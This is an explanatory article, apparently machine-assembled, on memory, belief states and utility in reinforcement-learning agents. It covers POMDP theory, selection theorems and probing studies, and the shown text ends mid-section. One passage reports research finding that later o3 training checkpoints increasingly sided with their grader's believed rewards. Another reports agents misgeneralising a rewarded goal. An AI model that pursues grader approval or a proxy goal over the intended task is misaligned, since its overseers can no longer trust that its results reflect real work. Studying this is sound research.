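# Internal state in reinforcement-learning agents and what it means for utility models

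## Memory, reward and utility in trained agents: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot body. At each time step it receives an observation (such as the pixels on a screen) and picks an action (such as pressing left). The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In most modern work the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while the agent acts.

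People who want to predict what a trained agent will do often model it as a memoryless utility maximiser, which uses only the present situation at each step to pick the action that leads to the outcome with the highest utility. This model is convenient because much of decision theory applies to it directly. How well it fits depends on whether trained agents carry information or plans from one step to the next. If they do, it also depends on whether the past affects only their beliefs or also their preferences.

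### Fully and partly observed environments

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action) and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so that knowing earlier states as well would not change the probabilities. The agent sees the state in full. Its task is to make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

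r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Maximising this sum is equivalent to maximising total undiscounted reward in a game that has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step.

In most interesting environments, the agent can't observe the full state. A partly observed environment, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, rather than the state itself. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot maps its latest observation straight to an action, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness can get it out of loops, but to act well it has to use its history, which is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. In general, a policy is a rule that maps histories to actions,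 and a memoryless policy is the special case that uses only the current observation.

Histories get long, and there is a standard way to compress them. The belief state is the probability of each latent state (the part of the environment that the agent cannot see), given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one b′:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

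The agent pushes its old probabilities through the transition function, weights each state by how well it accounts for the new observation, and rescales so that the total is 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row and a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. An agent that starts with probability ⅓ on each non-goal cell, moves east and does not see the goal should now put 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 on the first, second and fourth cells. After another move east, still without seeing the goal, it should put 0.736 on the fourth cell. Because the three cells look the same, this shift comes entirely from the agent's history of moves and observations.

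Once the agent has the correct belief, nothing else in the history would improve its choice. The problem becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the agent can plan from its current belief alone (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*). A rule that maps beliefs to actions needs no memory, but producing the belief does, so whether an agent is "memoryless" depends on what counts as its input. Computing the belief exactly also requires a full model of the environment, and is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022, *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*). Practical agents therefore learn directly from the history.

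### When memory is unnecessary

Much of the support for the memoryless picture comes from a theorem. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some memoryless policy does at least as well, from every starting state, as any other policy. Jamieson notes in lecture slides for a University of Washington course that this is surprising because the other policies include ones that randomise, change over time and use the whole history. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025) give a computer-checked proof in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*.

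Szepesvári's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* give a short argument that, from a fixed starting state, a memoryless policy can match the expected return of any policy that uses memory. For any policy, let ν(s, a) be the sum of the discounted probabilities that the agent is in state s and takes action a at time 0, time 1, time 2 and so on. The expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of ν(s, a) times the reward for taking a in s, so two policies with the same ν have the same expected return. A little algebra shows that a memoryless policy has the same ν as the original if it picks a in s with probability ν(s, a) divided by the sum of ν(s, ·) over all actions. A single policy is best from every starting state if it always chooses an action that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted expected optimal value of the next state.

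The result depends on conditions that include full observation and an infinite discounted horizon. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that with a fixed deadline, the best action usually depends on how many steps remain, so the agent must keep track of that number unless the observation includes it.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only that a memoryless policy would suffice, not that training will produce one. Szepesvári notes that ties between best actions can be extremely common (imagine duplicating one of the buttons). An agent that alternates between two equally good buttons according to which one it pressed last is using memory, but it is as optimal as an agent that uses none. Trained networks are also rarely optimal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field has precise models of environments but no agreed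 model of an agent. The theorem is a good example, since it describes the problem without specifying how the agent solving it works.

### Three things called "state"

Discussions of memory in agents easily become confusing because "state" can mean the state of the environment or any of at least three things inside the agent.

Within-step activations are the numbers a network computes from the current observation and discards once it has acted. A network might work out several moves ahead in a single pass and still keep none of those results for the next step.

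Internal state is information inside the agent, apart from its fixed weights, that depends on earlier time steps and can affect later actions. It does not have to be about the environment. For example, *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) treats readings from an internal clock and internally generated random numbers as part of an agent's state.

Weights also record the past, because training shaped them. The teaching page *Long Short-Term Memory* treats them as a slow long-term memory, alongside the fast memory of the activations. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines "agent state" to include learned knowledge as well as a summary of the current situation. Counting the weights as memory makes sense while the agent is still learning. Once training stops, though, the weights are the same in every game, so they cannot record what happened three moves ago in the current game.

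The phrase "hidden state" adds to the confusion because it is used for two different things. Bakker, whose maze experiment comes up below, uses it for the latent state, the part of the environment that the agent can't see. Lambrechts and colleagues use it for the recurrent state, which is the vector inside the agent's own recurrent network.

Designers give agents a past in several ways. The crudest is to stack recent observations. In the Atari games that many researchers use as a benchmark, one frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the usual practice is to feed in four consecutive frames, which researchers generally treat as full observation. The network can then be memoryless with respect to the stack, while the system as a whole keeps a short buffer. A recurrent network instead passes a vector of numbers, the recurrent state, from each step to the next:

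hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The function u is learned, so training determines what the network keeps. Transformers, the third option, store a window of past inputs and use attention, a learned weighting, to draw on the ones that matter now. Stacks and windows both lose anything older than the buffer. A recurrent state has no such cut-off, but training it to hold information for a long time can be hard.

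A recurrent agent's success is also weaker evidence of memory than it looks. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control simulated bodies with either the positions or the velocities hidden. More often than not, recurrent agents with this partial view outperformed memoryless agents that saw everything. Since the memoryless agents already had the hidden information, recovering it cannot explain the recurrent agents' advantage. Something else about the network or its training must have helped.

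### Reward and utility

A utility function describes what an agent pursues. It assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent acts as if to maximise the expected number. Reward is a number that the training process uses to change the agent's weights. People often confuse the two, partly because the textbook reinforcement-learning problem is to maximise reward.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward and utility are different kinds of thing. Reward changes the network so that certain kinds of action become more likely in certain kinds of situation. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training may strengthen computations that recognise and move rubbish, without the robot ever representing reward. Turner's argument is about how training works in methods that adjust a policy directly, and it allows that some agents could come to pursue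 reward.

Experiments have shown that agents can learn a goal different from the one they were rewarded for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Their behaviour fitted "move right" better than "get the coin". Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less common.

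Other evidence suggests that trained agents can come to pursue reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from successive stages of a training run and gave paired copies opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded. Later versions sided with the grader more. The measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. A trained agent may therefore pursue reward or a stand-in such as "right", and you have to examine the agent to find out which.

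Reward is also limited in which preferences it can express. Abel and colleagues report a result by Bowling and others showing that a standard reward function can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for expected utility, plus a fifth about timing. One of the four, completeness, requires a ranking (ties allowed) between every pair of options. A standard reward function therefore can't capture incomplete preferences, where some pairs are neither ranked nor treated as equally good.

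### The two claims in the memoryless utility maximiser

To call an agent a memoryless utility maximiser is to make two claims, one about its memory and one about its preferences. The first is that its actions depend only on its present observation. The second is that it ranks external outcomes, meaning things that happen in the environment, and that this ranking doesn't depend on how it reached its present situation.

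An agent can have internal state without its preferences depending on its history. Someone who remembers where they parked has internal state, but wants the car just as much whichever level it is on. Preferences are path-dependent when the ranking of the same external outcomes differs with the route taken. Such preferences require some record of the route, either inside the agent or as a trace it can observe in the world, so internal state makes them possible but does not guarantee them. Showing that an agent has internal state is therefore not enough to show that it has no ordinary utility function, without further evidence that its preferences are path-dependent.

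### A worked example: the T-maze

The T-maze is a minimal test of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used it to test how long a recurrent network could remember a fact. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it observes 011 if the goal is to the north and 110 if the goal is to the south. It then observes 101 at every step in the corridor and 010 at the junction. The correct turn at the junction earns a reward of 4, the wrong turn earns −0.1, and either turn ends the episode.

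Suppose the two cues are equally likely. A memoryless agent sees 010 at the junction in both cases, so it must turn north with the same probability p in both. Its chance of success is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. Its expected reward at the junction is at most (4 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 1.95. An agent that keeps one bit, north or south, can succeed every time and collect 4. No amount of cleverness within a single step closes that gap.

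The calculation assumes that the agent can store the bit only in its internal state. In a wider maze, it could walk along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, then use its position to tell which cue it had seen. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a version that prevents this. The agent cannot act on the cue for a set number of steps, and the game then moves the agent to the centre of the maze.

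Training may not find a one-bit memory solution, even though one bit is enough for this task. Bakker ran each method ten times at corridor lengths from 5 to 70. The LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what enters and leaves its memory cells, succeeded in every run up to length 50, and its performance declined gradually after that. A simpler recurrent network succeeded only in much shorter corridors. A table-based agent with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off performed worst. Bakker thinks this is probably because the agent, unlike the two networks, did not explicitly compute how its performance depended on past events, which made it less effective at crediting a success to the earlier steps that led to it.

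Training can also produce agents that store more information than the task needs. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports on networks that learned a T-maze by copying an expert. Most successful networks carried exactly log₂ R bits down the corridor, where R is the number of possible cues, but with two cues, where one bit is enough, some carried as much as 1.5 bits. Agents may also need to replace what they have stored. In the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent gets a new cue before each of a series of junctions, and it can turn the wrong way if it keeps using an old one.

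An observer who saw only the junction might conclude that the successful agent's preferences keep changing, since it goes north in some episodes and south in others from the same spot. But if we describe the outcomes as "reaches the goal" and "misses the goal", the agent has the same preference every time. The memory claim has failed, but this doesn't affect the preference claim.

Bakker's maze cannot reveal a preference that depends on the agent's past, because the cue always carries information about where the goal is. Evidence against the preference claim would require a maze with a red block at one end and a blue block at the other in every episode, both visible from the junction, and a cue that carries no information about either. An agent that went to red after one cue and to blue after the other might be indifferent between them and use the cue only to break the tie. But if it also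 accepted a longer walk to reach red after the first cue, and a longer walk to reach blue after the second, its ranking of the same two outcomes would depend on its past.

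## Proofs that good performance requires memory

An agent can plan optimally from the correct belief state, so one kind of memory is sufficient for good performance in a partly observed environment. This doesn't show that memory is necessary, because an agent that works differently might do just as well. The T-maze calculation is a small proof that memory is necessary, since it covers every memoryless agent.

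More general proofs of this kind would let researchers infer internal state from performance alone. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical results show only that belief states are sufficient for good performance. Nayebi's own results show what an agent must contain, given how well it performs. Such results are called "selection theorems", a term Nayebi credits to the researcher John Wentworth.

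### The good regulator theorem

A well-known early attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system whose state varies at random and a regulator that picks a response. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby define a successful regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. They prove that the simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same state, and they call this mapping from states to responses a model of the system.

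The proof supposes that an optimal regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator could not have been optimal. Every response it uses in that state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator would use just one of those responses.

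This is much weaker than the paper's title. The proof lets the regulator respond to the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't need to infer or remember anything. The mapping can even be constant, so a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a heating system that reliably keeps a house at 45 °C meets it perfectly.

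Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator sees only some evidence about the system's state and tries to maximise expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then responds the same way to any two pieces of evidence that give the same probabilities for the state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a matching result for entropy. It also stresses that these theorems, like the original, concern only the relation between inputs and outputs, so a regulator that behaves as if it calculates probabilities could be a lookup table.

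Wentworth's second step adds a delay, so the regulator needs memory. The regulator sees the evidence, stores something, loses access to the evidence, and only then learns which of many games it has to play. Suppose the games are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities require different play in at least one of them. An optimal regulator must then store something different for each set of probabilities. If it also stores as little as it can, its memory holds exactly the information in the probabilities. This proves that something equivalent to a belief state is necessary, but only for agents that play perfectly, and trained agents rarely do.

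### Recovering a model of the world from a policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow for imperfect agents, but only in fully observed environments. They assume the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

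Richens and colleagues then show how to extract the environment's transition probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching its first move. Say we want the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. We offer the agent two ways to win:

- start with action L, then try a in s a set number of times and land in s′ at most k times;
- start with action R, then make the same tries and land in s′ more than k times.

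The first move commits the agent to one option. For small k the second option is more likely to succeed, and for large k the first is. A perfect agent switches when k reaches the median number of landings, which is close to P times the number of tries. With 100 tries and P = 0.3, it switches at k = 30, so the switching point reveals P. An imperfect agent switches somewhere nearby, and the error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

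|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and goals up to depth 100, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value for a perfect agent, and within about 0.09 for an agent that may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent. With long goals, the model can therefore be estimated accurately even when the agent often fails. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such procedure can extract anything useful from an agent that is good only at goals one step ahead.

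A version of the method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

A capable agent need not carry its model of the world in memory. Transition probabilities are the same in every episode, so the agent can hold them in its fixed weights, which don't count as internal state. The extraction procedure also pieces the model together from the agent's answers to many separate goals, so the whole model need not be active at any one time. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, and they leave open whether the agent uses it to plan.

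The goals in the proof don't require much memory either. After its first move, the agent can keep returning to s and taking action a. It doesn't have to count its landings, because the count doesn't affect what it should do next.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to partly observed environments, provided that δ is below ½. In the proof, a policy that is optimal for these goals chooses its first move deliberately and then acts entirely at random, ignoring its observations. Because there is no time limit, random actions eventually produce all the required tries. This works even if every state looks the same, and the agent may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. The agent uses its knowledge of the world only to choose the first move, and afterwards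 it has to remember only that it has made that move.

Cifuentes's result also depends on defining the goals by the true states of the environment. If the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing how the underlying world works.

### Bets on future observations

In a partly observed environment, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi therefore tests what the agent can predict about future observations. A test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a "yes". In the T-maze, one test is to go north at the junction and see whether the goal appears.

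Given the history so far, a test has some probability p of coming out yes. The agent bets yes or no, the prescribed actions follow, and the agent wins if it bet correctly. The bet does not affect the environment. The agent does best by betting on the more likely answer, which wins with probability ½ + m, where the margin m = |p − ½| measures how far the test is from a coin flip.

Now suppose that an agent backs the less likely answer with probability w. It wins with probability

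(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

Nayebi measures its performance by normalised regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. Dividing the shortfall, 2mw, by the best rate gives

regret = 2mw ÷ (½ + m) = w × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m)

The factor after w grows with the margin. So on any test with a margin of at least γ, the regret is at least w × c(γ), where

c(γ) = 4γ ÷ (1 + 2γ)

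This constant is the minimum regret from always betting the wrong way on such a test. It is about 0.33 for γ = 0.1 and 0.75 for γ = 0.3, and it approaches 1 as γ approaches ½. Wrong bets on tests that are nearly coin flips add very little regret, so low regret is weak evidence of how an agent handles them.

### The memory theorem

To relate the agent's bets to its memory, let M be everything the bets depend on apart from the agent's weights and the test itself. For a memoryless agent, M is the latest observation, and for a recurrent agent it also includes the recurrent state.

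Nayebi calls two histories aliased if they end in the same observation and M is the same after both. Suppose a test separates such a pair, meaning that its probability of coming out yes is at least ½ + γ after the first history and at most ½ − γ after the second. Because M is the same, the agent bets yes with the same probability q after both. It therefore bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, which averages to ½ whatever q is. The average regret over the pair is therefore at least c(γ) ÷ 2.

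A full evaluation draws many pairs of histories and many tests. Some draws will combine an aliased pair with a test that separates it, and the probability of this is the aliased mass. Regret on the other draws can't be negative, so

average pair regret ≥ aliased mass × c(γ) ÷ 2

The theorem is most useful as a test for memory. If an agent's measured regret is lower than this bound allows for a memoryless agent, the agent is using something from its history besides the latest observation.

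In the T-maze, the relevant pair of histories is the two that lead to the junction, one with each cue. Suppose the agent can see the goal when it gets there, and let the only test be whether going north reaches the goal. Going north is certain to reach it after one cue and certain to miss it after the other, so we can take γ as close to ½ as we like, and c(γ) approaches 1. A memoryless agent aliases the pair every time, so its aliased mass is 1. The bound on its regret therefore approaches ½, which agrees with the direct calculation that a memoryless agent succeeds half the time.

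The theorem also covers less clear-cut cases. Suppose the separating tests come out yes at least 80% of the time after one history and at most 20% after the other, so that γ = 0.3 and c(γ) = 0.75. An agent with an aliased mass of 0.4 must then have an average regret of at least 0.4 × 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.15. An agent with a measured average regret of 0.10 may still confuse some histories that it ought to distinguish, but its aliased mass can be at most 2 × 0.10 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.27.

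This bears on internal state much more directly than the work of Richens and colleagues does. The two histories can occur in different episodes with the same weights and end in the same observation, so the agent cannot tell which one it is in from the weights and the observation alone. Nayebi's theorem also allows the agent to randomise and needs only low average regret, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem needs a guarantee for every goal.

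An agent can win these bets without storing exact probabilities. It should bet yes whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so even perfect betting doesn't reveal which number, if any, it is using. Nayebi estimates the probability by letting the agent choose between betting that the test comes out yes and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As the lottery's chance rises, a good agent switches to the lottery when that chance is about equal to the probability of a yes. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ + 1 ÷ (4K²). With ten lotteries and zero regret, this bound is 0.0025, a typical error of at most 0.05. An agent that does well on these harder bets must have access to something much closer to a belief state.

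### Limits of the memory theorem

The memories that the theorem requires depend on the tasks, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish situations that its tasks never test. The theorem also guarantees little about memory for rare tasks. Suppose that 1% of the bets concern one topic, that c(γ) is 0.75, and that the agent's overall regret is 0.01. The limit on aliased mass within that topic is then 2 × 0.01 ÷ (0.01 × 0.75), or about 2.7. Since the mass can never exceed 1, the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that forgets everything relevant to that topic.

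The theorem is harder to apply to most trained game-playing agents because they never make explicit bets. The T-maze avoids this problem because turning north amounts to betting that the goal is there. In many games, though, the same move is best after both histories, so remembering which one occurred doesn't improve the agent's score, and a high score is no evidence of memory. To apply the theorem to a real agent, you would have to find decisions where the best move depends on something the agent can no longer see.

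Even then, you could not use the theorem to work out where to look inside the agent, because M is any summary of the history that determines the agent's bets and need not correspond to a particular place in the network. It could be a recurrent state, or a window of past inputs that a transformer rereads at every step. An agent might also leave itself a mark in the environment, in which case the two histories would end in different observations and the theorem would not apply to them.

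What regret shows about memory also depends on the benchmark. Nayebi compares the agent with the best bettor who knows the same history, so the agent isn't penalized for not knowing what nobody in its position could know. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a stricter benchmark, a decision-maker who knows the full state. When the states compatible with a history have no best action in common, some regret remains however good the agent's memory is, so high regret on this measure doesn't prove that the agent has forgotten anything.

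The theorem does not address what the agent values, because the task fixes what counts as winning. One of Nayebi's corollaries shows how easily memory could be mistaken for values. Suppose a hidden "regime" determines which bet is right, so the same test calls for a yes in one regime and a no in the other. An agent with low regret must then keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares the variables that track it to the moods and bodily drives that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about feelings. As in the T-maze, an agent's behaviour can change with what it remembers without its preferences changing. Coherence arguments, which try to derive a utility function from the consistency of an agent's choices, start from different premises.

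### Is the model in the agent or in the observer?

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a very different view of what these theorems can establish. Artificial-life researchers have built many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can still interpret every good regulator as having a model, though the model may be trivial.

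The agent and its environment are modelled as two deterministic machines that affect each other. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combined states that the two machines never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in internal state x, the observer can then interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that appear alongside x in the collection. Because the machines never leave the collection, these beliefs stay consistent with what the agent does and senses.

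This works for a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the environment is somewhere in the collection. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects one by one and whose attributed beliefs would change with the evidence. They accept that taking the doorstop's model seriously may not be a good idea. But on their account, even the detective's model depends partly on the interpreter, so a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same system.

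Nayebi's theorem does distinguish the doorstop from the detective. If M never changes, every pair of histories is aliased, and the doorstop will have high regret on any set of bets that often separates them. Virgo and colleagues can cover every good regulator because they require so little of it, whereas Nayebi's theorem requires success on varied bets, so its conclusion rules out the trivial case. The observer still chooses the tests, but once they are fixed, whether the agent responds differently to two histories is a fact about the agent.

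Virgo and colleagues' point still counts against Nayebi's description of the memory as "belief-like". The yes-or-no bets require the agent to tell certain histories apart, which a detective could do with a list of names and no probabilities. The lottery bets also require the agent's choices to track how likely each answer is. But they constrain only what the agent does with its memory, and two agents that bet identically could store the information in different forms.

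## Decoding what recurrent agents remember

Nayebi's theorem can show that an agent has memory, but not where in the network the memory is or what it holds. To find out, researchers studying a recurrent agent usually start with its recurrent state. The numbers in that state are unlabeled, so they train a probe, a separate and much simpler model that predicts some fact about the game from those numbers.

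### Training and testing a probe

To test whether an agent in the T-maze carries the cue down the corridor, you run the trained agent for many episodes with its weights fixed. At every step you save the recurrent state h and a label, say 1 if the goal is to the north and 0 if it is to the south. The simulator has the label even when the agent can't see the goal. You then fit a rule that predicts the label from h. The simplest rule is linear:

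ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that bring the predictions closest to the labels. The agent itself doesn't change.

A probe with hundreds of weights can fit coincidences in its data, so its score has to come from data not used to fit it. Holding out whole episodes is safer than splitting the time steps at random, because the recurrent state often changes little from one step to the next. If step 500 is in the fitting data and step 501 is in the test data, the probe can score well by matching near-duplicates. For yes-or-no labels, the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. For quantities such as position, it is often R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

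Researchers also have to decide how powerful the probe should be. A small neural network can find information that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute things the agent never computed. For example, a large enough network could calculate the agent's position from a complete record of its moves.

### Baselines

A probe can score well even if the agent remembers nothing. The recurrent state takes in the current observation at every step, so the probe may be decoding only what is on the screen. The standard check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation and compare the scores.

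Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran this check on IRIS and DIAMOND, two learned game simulators trained to predict how a game will continue rather than to play it. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, a linear probe on IRIS recovered the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9994, only slightly better than the 0.9989 from a linear probe on the raw pixels.

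The scores for the ball's horizontal position aren't evidence of memory either, even though the probe reached 0.85 on IRIS and −1.31 on raw pixels. The ball is normally visible, but a linear probe can't pick it out of the pixels. A probe on only the IRIS component that compresses each frame separately already reached 0.83, so earlier frames account for at most 0.02 of the IRIS score.

A fair baseline for memory has to process the current observation well but keep nothing from earlier observations. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) used such a baseline, a probe on a compressed version of the current image. Raw accuracy can also mislead. In the smaller mazes, a constant guess got 80.8% accuracy on the layout of the walls, so a probe with 85% would have learned very little. All the models with memory beat the memoryless baseline, but only barely when predicting the walls of the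 larger mazes.

Another useful control is an untrained recurrent network with random weights. Such a network still mixes past inputs into its state, so only a decoding score above its score shows that training shaped what the agent remembers.

### Position in a foraging game

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) applied probes to agents in a fairly rich game called ForageWorld. Each episode takes place in a newly generated grid of 96 × 96 squares, of which the agent sees a 9 × 11 window. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The agents were model-free, meaning they had no separate component for simulating the environment and planning with it. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 512 units as its memory and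 trained for 3 billion time steps.

The trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops and later went back to food patches by direct routes. Agents with a memoryless layer in place of the recurrent one often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each time offset. For example, one probe estimated where the agent had been 20 steps earlier, and another estimated where it would be 50 steps later. They fitted the probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. For offsets of up to 50–100 steps into both the past and the future, the probes beat a baseline built from the agent's average displacement. The probes worked for directions fixed to the arena but not for directions relative to the agent's body.

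The paper presents this as planning-like behaviour that emerges from ordinary training, but one of its own controls suggests otherwise for position. An extra training objective required the agents to output their position relative to their starting point at every step. When the experimenters removed this objective, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The original agents tracked their position because training directly taught them to. Agents without the objective moved around in much the same way but did worse in large arenas, so tracking position probably helped.

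Decoding future positions is also weaker evidence of planning than it looks. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena must have come from the west, and if it moves far it can only go back that way. A probe that can decode the agent's current position can therefore partly predict where it was 50 steps ago and where it will be in 50 steps, even if the agent has no memory of its route and no plan. The average-displacement baseline doesn't rule this out. A probe given the agent's true current position would have been a better comparison. There is some sign that the agent's state encodes more than its current position, because the probes for past and future relied on increasingly different units as the offset grew.

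The agents' choices are better evidence that they used their history. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit. They assumed that the agent made each decision 50 steps before it ate. Agents favoured patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. They also favoured patches they had visited more recently, though this may partly reflect a preference for closer patches. These choices don't suggest path-dependent preferences, because an agent can use its memory to choose a patch without its preferences depending on its history.

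### Maps in agents that cannot see

An earlier study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), found decodable memory in agents trained only on reward. The agents had to reach a given point in simulated houses without sight, touch or hearing. At each step an agent received only the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading, so it had to remember where the walls were.

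The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never entered, mostly by following walls. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agents' memory to the present observation, success fell to almost zero. Performance kept improving as the agents could use more past observations, up to about 1,000 steps. Part of this effect could be because the agents had never trained with a shortened memory, but other agents that trained with a 256-step limit also performed worse than the unrestricted ones.

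A linear probe on the recurrent state detected whether the agent's last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on held-out data. Ten of the state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. The raw observation alone could not have revealed a collision, because the agent had no collision sensor and a single position doesn't show whether the last move fell short. The network had to combine the new position with information from the previous step.

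Wijmans and colleagues then trained a neural network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final recurrent state, covering only places within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two plans covered. The average was 32.5%, against 12.5% for an untrained agent that had moved along the same path. Some of the detail came from the decoder, which had learned what houses are like. For example, when an agent walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

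They also copied the final recurrent state into a second agent, which then had to make the same journey. On a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, the second agent scored 85%, against 63% for the first. It scored 13 points higher than second agents that started with an empty memory, which is the fairer comparison. The copied memory helped just as much on the return journey, so it was not simply a list of moves to repeat.

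The agents' memories were incomplete, and probes for past positions made larger errors on detours that had looped back on themselves. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map test on agents with a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of maps, although those agents had strictly more information. They suspect that the sighted agents had found an easier way to solve the task. This is a reason not to assume that a capable agent must carry the map a human designer would have given it.

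One side experiment shows the difference between internal state and knowledge in the weights. An agent trained in a single house with a fixed coordinate system learned the shortest paths, but it succeeded every time in that house and failed every time in new ones. Its knowledge of the house was in its weights, whereas the other agents had to build up theirs again in their internal state in each episode.

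### Predicting what OpenAI Five would do

The best-known early attempt to decode plans used OpenAI Five, a team of five recurrent networks that played the battle game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the team won 99.4% of 7,257 games in a public challenge. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small neural networks on the recurrent state to predict coming events, such as which building a player would attack or whether a player was about to die.

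The labels had to express how soon an event would happen. If x is 1 when the event is about to occur and 0 otherwise, the label y at time t was

yₜ = max(γ yₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900

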